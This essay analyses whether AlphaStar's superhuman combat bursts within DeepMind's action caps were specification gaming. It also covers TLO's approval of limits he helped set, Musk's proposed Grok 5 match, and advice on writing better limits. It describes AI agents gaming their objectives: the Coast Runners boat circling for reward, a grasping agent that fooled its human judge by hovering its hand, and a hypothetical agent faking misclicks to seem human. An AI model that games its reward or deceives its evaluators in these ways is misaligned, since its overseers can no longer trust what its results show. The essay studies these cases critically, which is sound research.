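Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no universally accepted notion of fairness in real-time human–computer matches", so they set the interface, camera, action limits and delays in consultation with professional players and Blizzard employees. Their paper includes a statement from TLO.

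TLO wrote that the new limits made AlphaStar feel very different from the version in the January show match. He thought it was better than people in some ways and worse in others. Overall, it felt "very fair" to him, like an opponent playing a real game of StarCraft. He also said he had advised the team to help make sure AlphaStar had no unfair advantages.

According to the paper, TLO was one of its authors and a member of the team. In its announcement, published the same day, DeepMind said that AlphaStar had played under "professionally approved conditions". It credited TLO's help with the limits and listed him among the team, but the caption under his quotation calls him only a professional player. DeepMind also quoted MaNa and a third professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, both of whom had advised the company. MaNa said the limits made for compelling games and that he could still spot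 weaknesses. Kelazhur credited AlphaStar with the reflexes and speed of the best professionals. Neither said in these quotations that the conditions were fair.

TLO was therefore judging limits that he had helped to set, in a paper that would benefit from his approval. He could still be right, because few people were better placed to compare the agents. He had lost five games to the earlier ones, and his remarks about multitasking suggest that he had played the new version too. A bigger reason for caution is that DeepMind had also consulted TLO and Blizzard about its first cap, which let AlphaStar take 50 actions in five seconds.

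Korzekwa, writing before DeepMind published its new limits, thought the value of professional players' advice on them would depend on how DeepMind obtained it. If professionals could watch or play the agent while DeepMind adjusted the limits, they would probably arrive at good ones. He was less confident that they could find good limits just by thinking about numbers, since he had struggled to find a good cap himself, even with replays to study.

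Other people can check published measurements. With DeepMind's tables of effective actions per minute (EPM) and its replays, a sceptic can test whether AlphaStar's peak speed was lower than people's, whatever TLO felt. But someone has to decide what to measure. The human peak of 4,166 EPM shows how badly a raw count can mislead. Korzekwa doubted that even months of further work would fully settle what counts as human performance. An experienced player may also notice an advantage that no one has thought to measure, such as an unnaturally precise retreat.

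For these reasons, measurements should count for more than experts' approval in judging whether an agent kept within a limit. Experts are most useful for saying which limits matter. TLO knew he was playing an agent, but DeepMind could have combined measurement with expert judgment by asking professionals outside the project to play a mix of people and agents under anonymous names, and to rate each opponent's control before learning which were agents.

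### Musk's proposed match between Grok 5 and T1

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a 2026 match between Grok 5, a model his company xAI was developing, and the best human team at League of Legends. League of Legends is a five-against-five game by Riot Games, similar to Dota 2. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his two conditions. Grok could look at the monitor only through a camera, seeing no more than a person with 20/20 vision would, and its reaction latency and click rate would be "no faster than human". Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the South Korean team that had won the last three world championships, accepted, and that a co-founder of Riot replied that they should discuss it.

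The match does not appear to have taken place by early December 2026. In November 2025, Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) reported that Grok 5 was expected in the first quarter of 2026. But in July 2026 the model's developer, by then called SpaceXAI, was still releasing Grok 4.5, according to Moon's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).

Musk's conditions were stricter about input than anything DeepMind or OpenAI had accepted. *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* (Ngo, 2025) reports that the program would have no direct access to the game's code or data. The comparison with 20/20 vision is still incomplete, because it describes how sharply a person sees what they are looking at. A camera that was equally sharp over the whole monitor would capture more than any player sees at one moment.

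The limits on output were much vaguer. Musk gave no number of milliseconds or clicks, and he did not say which human he meant. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took the limit to be average human ability, but "no faster than human" could also mean the fastest person alive. Simple reactions take about 250 milliseconds on average, but 140 or less for the fastest people. A limit on click rate must also specify the period over which clicks are counted, as AlphaStar's first cap showed, and Musk's post did not. The post also set no limit on click accuracy.

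Musk also said Grok 5 would learn a game by reading the instructions and experimenting. He didn't say how much it could experiment before the match, or whether one model would control all five characters. T1's players have to talk to each other during fights, which a single model controlling all five characters would not need to do.

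## Was playing up to the limits specification gaming?

Specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which DeepMind researchers published about fifteen months after the AlphaStar broadcast. In one of its examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead.

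Krakovna and colleagues do not discuss AlphaStar, and the robot arm is an imperfect comparison because it earned its reward without doing what the researchers wanted. AlphaStar earned its reward by winning games of StarCraft II, which DeepMind did want, so if it gamed anything, it gamed the limits on how it could win.

### Reward, constraint and purpose

AlphaStar was rewarded mainly for winning, and the action cap restricted how it could win. The cap was meant to make a win count as evidence of good decisions made with roughly human mechanics. Scientific American wrote that the later limits were meant to ensure that AlphaStar was "out-thinking and not just out-clicking" people. Vinyals had already said, in remarks quoted in Pietikäinen's essay, that playing at very high APM doesn't help DeepMind measure its agents' progress and makes the benchmark useless.

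In December 2018 AlphaStar won all ten games while staying within its cap, but no one could tell from the results whether its decisions or its unit control had won them. AlphaStar had earned the reward and obeyed the constraint, but the cap had not achieved its purpose.

Rewards and constraints also affect training differently. A reward for winning always pushes the agent towards whatever wins more, while a cap has no effect until the agent reaches it. A cap of 600 APM restricts an agent acting at 590 no more than one acting at 200. So if extra actions win games, only habits learned from human players will keep the agent well below the cap. A small penalty for every action, which some readers proposed after the broadcast, would discourage extra actions at any speed.

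Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the task specification, so their definition covers a cap that software around the agent enforces. The first formal definition, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, is narrower. The paper compares a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, with the true reward, which measures what the designers want. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

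Applying this to AlphaStar requires expressing the purpose of the cap as a reward, for instance +1 only for games that the agent would also have won with a professional's speed and precision. Suppose an early agent wins 50% of its games under the cap and would win 40% with human mechanics. More training then perfects its control of Stalkers but neglects everything else, and these rates change to 70% and 30%. The proxy reward, winning under the cap, has risen while the true reward has fallen, so the proxy is hackable. A tighter cap would help by ruling out some of the play that earns the proxy reward but not the true one.

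These percentages are invented, because DeepMind published no such test for an agent that had been through reinforcement learning.

### The case for the label

The argument that AlphaStar gamed its fair-play specification has four premises:

1. DeepMind set limits under which a win was meant to count.
2. AlphaStar stayed within them.
3. DeepMind wanted the limits to keep the agent's mechanics roughly human.
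4. AlphaStar's mechanics in battle went beyond human ones, and training had pushed them there because that won games.

The first three points are hard to dispute. Vinyals gave the figures for the cap, the software dropped any excess actions, and DeepMind itself concluded in January that AlphaStar had won the matches by making better decisions.

One of the two claims in the last premise is that AlphaStar fought faster than people do. Korzekwa's study of the replays is good evidence for this, and DeepMind conceded that the agent's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals.

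The other claim, about training, has much less support. It matters because *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a 2018 list of cases, reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and an agent that clicks fast has not necessarily found a loophole. Silver said that reinforcement learning could change how long AlphaStar waited between actions, so training could have moved actions from quiet stretches into fights. But the agent may have copied this pattern from people. DeepMind could have checked by measuring an agent's speed in and out of fights, before and after reinforcement learning. If it rose sharply in fights and stayed the same elsewhere, training was probably responsible.

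### Objections

AlphaStar broke no rule and had no information from its training about the cap's purpose, which is a good reason not to call its play cheating. Its play could still count as specification gaming, because the robot arm also broke no rule and had no information about what its designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a badly specified task rather than to a flaw in the learning algorithm.

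Irpan blames DeepMind's presentation. Irpan argues that everything DeepMind said was true, but that saying the agent acted within human limits implied it would play like a very good professional. When its unit control was superhuman, viewers felt that DeepMind had broken an implicit contract. Irpan thinks viewers would not have minded an agent that used thousands of actions per minute throughout, since DeepMind would never have claimed that its speed was human. If Irpan is right, whether the same play counts as gaming depends on what the developers said the limits were for.

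People also save their effort for fights, and DeepMind's cap allowed for this by permitting higher rates over shorter windows. An agent that is quiet for a minute and then busy in battle is therefore not evidence of specification gaming. The speed and precision of the bursts are still evidence, since they were faster than any combat speed that Korzekwa could confidently credit to a professional.

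A more serious objection is that DeepMind may have set the limits too high because it measured people badly, counting their spam clicks and held keys. On this view AlphaStar exploited nothing, because it only played up to the limits it was given.

Krakovna and colleagues would probably still count the case, because their definition only requires that the specification and the intention differ. They trace some examples to assumptions the designers never noticed they were making. For instance, a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. The stricter 2018 wording would probably exclude an agent that merely acted at the permitted rate.

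AlphaStar's cap was too high for combat, and it didn't control how the agent spaced its actions within five seconds. Packing actions into a fraction of a second would be much more like a hack than acting steadily at a rate that was too generous. Pietikäinen reported bursts above 1,500 APM for fractions of a second. If the game counted most of those commands twice, the agent's own rate was about 750 actions a minute, only a quarter more than the average of 600 a minute allowed over five seconds. So the height of the cap was probably the bigger problem in practice.

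The answer also depends on which of DeepMind's aims we consider. Krakovna and colleagues say that loopholes don't matter when researchers only want to know whether an algorithm can solve hard tasks, and that it's even a good sign when the algorithm finds one. DeepMind shared this aim, hoping that AlphaStar's methods would help with other long sequences of predictions, such as weather forecasting. Superhuman unit control doesn't interfere with that aim, but it does undermine the claim that AlphaStar won through better decisions.

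For that claim, playing up to the limits was specification gaming in the broad sense of the 2020 definition, but it has not been proven to be specification gaming in the narrower sense of a clear hack.

### Four cases

The same questions about reward, constraint and purpose give different answers for other disputed play in these matches.

| Case | Helped to win | Within the rules | Defeated the purpose | Specification gaming? |
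|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar's bursts in combat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the broad sense |
| OpenAI Five's constant attacks with five couriers | Probably | Yes | Partly | Borderline |
| AlphaStar's selection of units off screen | Unknown | Yes | Little, by DeepMind's account | Mostly not |
| MaNa's repeated drops | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The combat bursts are the clearest example of specification gaming because DeepMind wrote the cap to prevent such a speed advantage. But the label is less certain because there is no evidence showing whether reinforcement learning produced the bursts. If agents that had only imitated people already fought this fast, the cap was too loose, but reinforcement learning had not exploited it.

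OpenAI Five's constant attacks resemble another example from Krakovna and colleagues. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, designers rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it circled through the same blocks instead of finishing the race. The extra couriers also changed the best way to play, though through the environment rather than the reward. But OpenAI Five used them to carry items, as intended, and its opponents had them too, so it was playing an altered game well. The result was misleading only as evidence about normal Dota 2, and OpenAI acknowledged that many observers felt they were watching a different game.

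Vinyals and colleagues say the ladder version of AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its ability to select units off screen, because of the habits it had learned from human games. That ability would undermine the purpose of the limits only if the agent used it to select units in ways a person couldn't match. A gap in the rules is not specification gaming on its own. The habits were still a weak safeguard, because they discouraged the behaviour without forbidding it, and longer training might have worn them away.

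MaNa won the live game by repeatedly sending the same transport into AlphaStar's base. He exploited a weakness in his opponent, which StarCraft II is meant to reward. DeepMind also wanted to test whether AlphaStar could resist such tricks. It wrote in its announcement that professionals had found it easy to beat earlier AI systems by provoking mistakes, and that it hoped training in a league would make agents more robust. So his win served the purpose of the match, although a strong human opponent would soon have stopped the trick.

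### Writing better limits

A limit should apply to the quantity that gives the advantage rather than to its average over a long stretch. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar was slower on average but faster when speed mattered. Irpan suggested adding a limit over a period of about one second, which would have restricted the sharpest bursts. But every rate is an average over some period, and the quantity that matters may be hard to count. For example, nobody has a reliable measure of useful actions. Limiting a program's speed also doesn't make it less precise.

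Designers should also measure how fast people act in the situations where the limit will restrict the agent. Professionals in Korzekwa's replays were usually fastest outside combat, so a cap drawn from whole games is far too loose for battles. A separate cap for combat, at 350 APM for example, would be closer to human play. But software would have to decide what counts as combat. Korzekwa judged this by eye, and an agent might learn to fight in ways that the software failed to recognise, such as attacking with a few units at a time.

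Agents should train under the limits that will apply in the match, because limits affect what they learn. In DeepMind's 2019 experiment, agents trained without a cap were weaker than those trained with the cap DeepMind chose. OpenAI Five had only a few days to adapt to a single courier before it lost at The International, although OpenAI did not blame the change. But a mismatch isn't always harmful. AlphaStar trained without the delay of about 110 milliseconds that it faced on the ladder, and it still reached Grandmaster.

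Training under a limit also has a drawback, because it teaches the agent to use everything the limit allows. Testing the agent under slightly stricter limits would show how much it depended on the last few permitted actions. If its results collapsed, the developers would have reason to examine how it had been using those actions.

The safest assumption is that optimisation will exploit any slack in the limits. Krakovna and colleagues warn that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that a poorer one misses, so limits that worked for one agent may fail for its successor. But this assumption does not always hold. OpenAI Five never learned to use its option to delay an action by a few frames, and the StarCraft agents without a cap did not win more by acting faster.

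Designers can look for unfair advantages that their limits still allow. DeepMind already trained exploiter agents to find weaknesses in its main agents. It could also have trained an agent solely to win fights under a proposed cap, and shown professional players the result before settling on the limits.

Developers could also build professionals' judgment directly into the reward. Krakovna and colleagues note that people often find it easier to recognise a good outcome than to specify one, and that a program can learn a reward from their feedback. But an agent can game that reward too. One that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging it. An agent rewarded for looking human might learn to add harmless misclicks while keeping its precision for the fights that mattered.

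Finally, developers should publish their limits before the result. DeepMind gave the figures for its cap only after the broadcast, more than a month after the matches. The delay allowed Pietikäinen to suspect that DeepMind had loosened the cap until the agent could win. If DeepMind had published the figures earlier, players could have objected to the five-second window before the matches.

The courier rule that OpenAI published before the Benchmark banned using couriers to scout or absorb attacks. Because a script controlled the program's couriers, the ban mainly restricted the human team. It did not limit the steady supply of healing items that shaped the program's style. OpenAI removed the extra couriers only after getting feedback from people who had watched the games, in time for The International, less than three weeks after the Benchmark.
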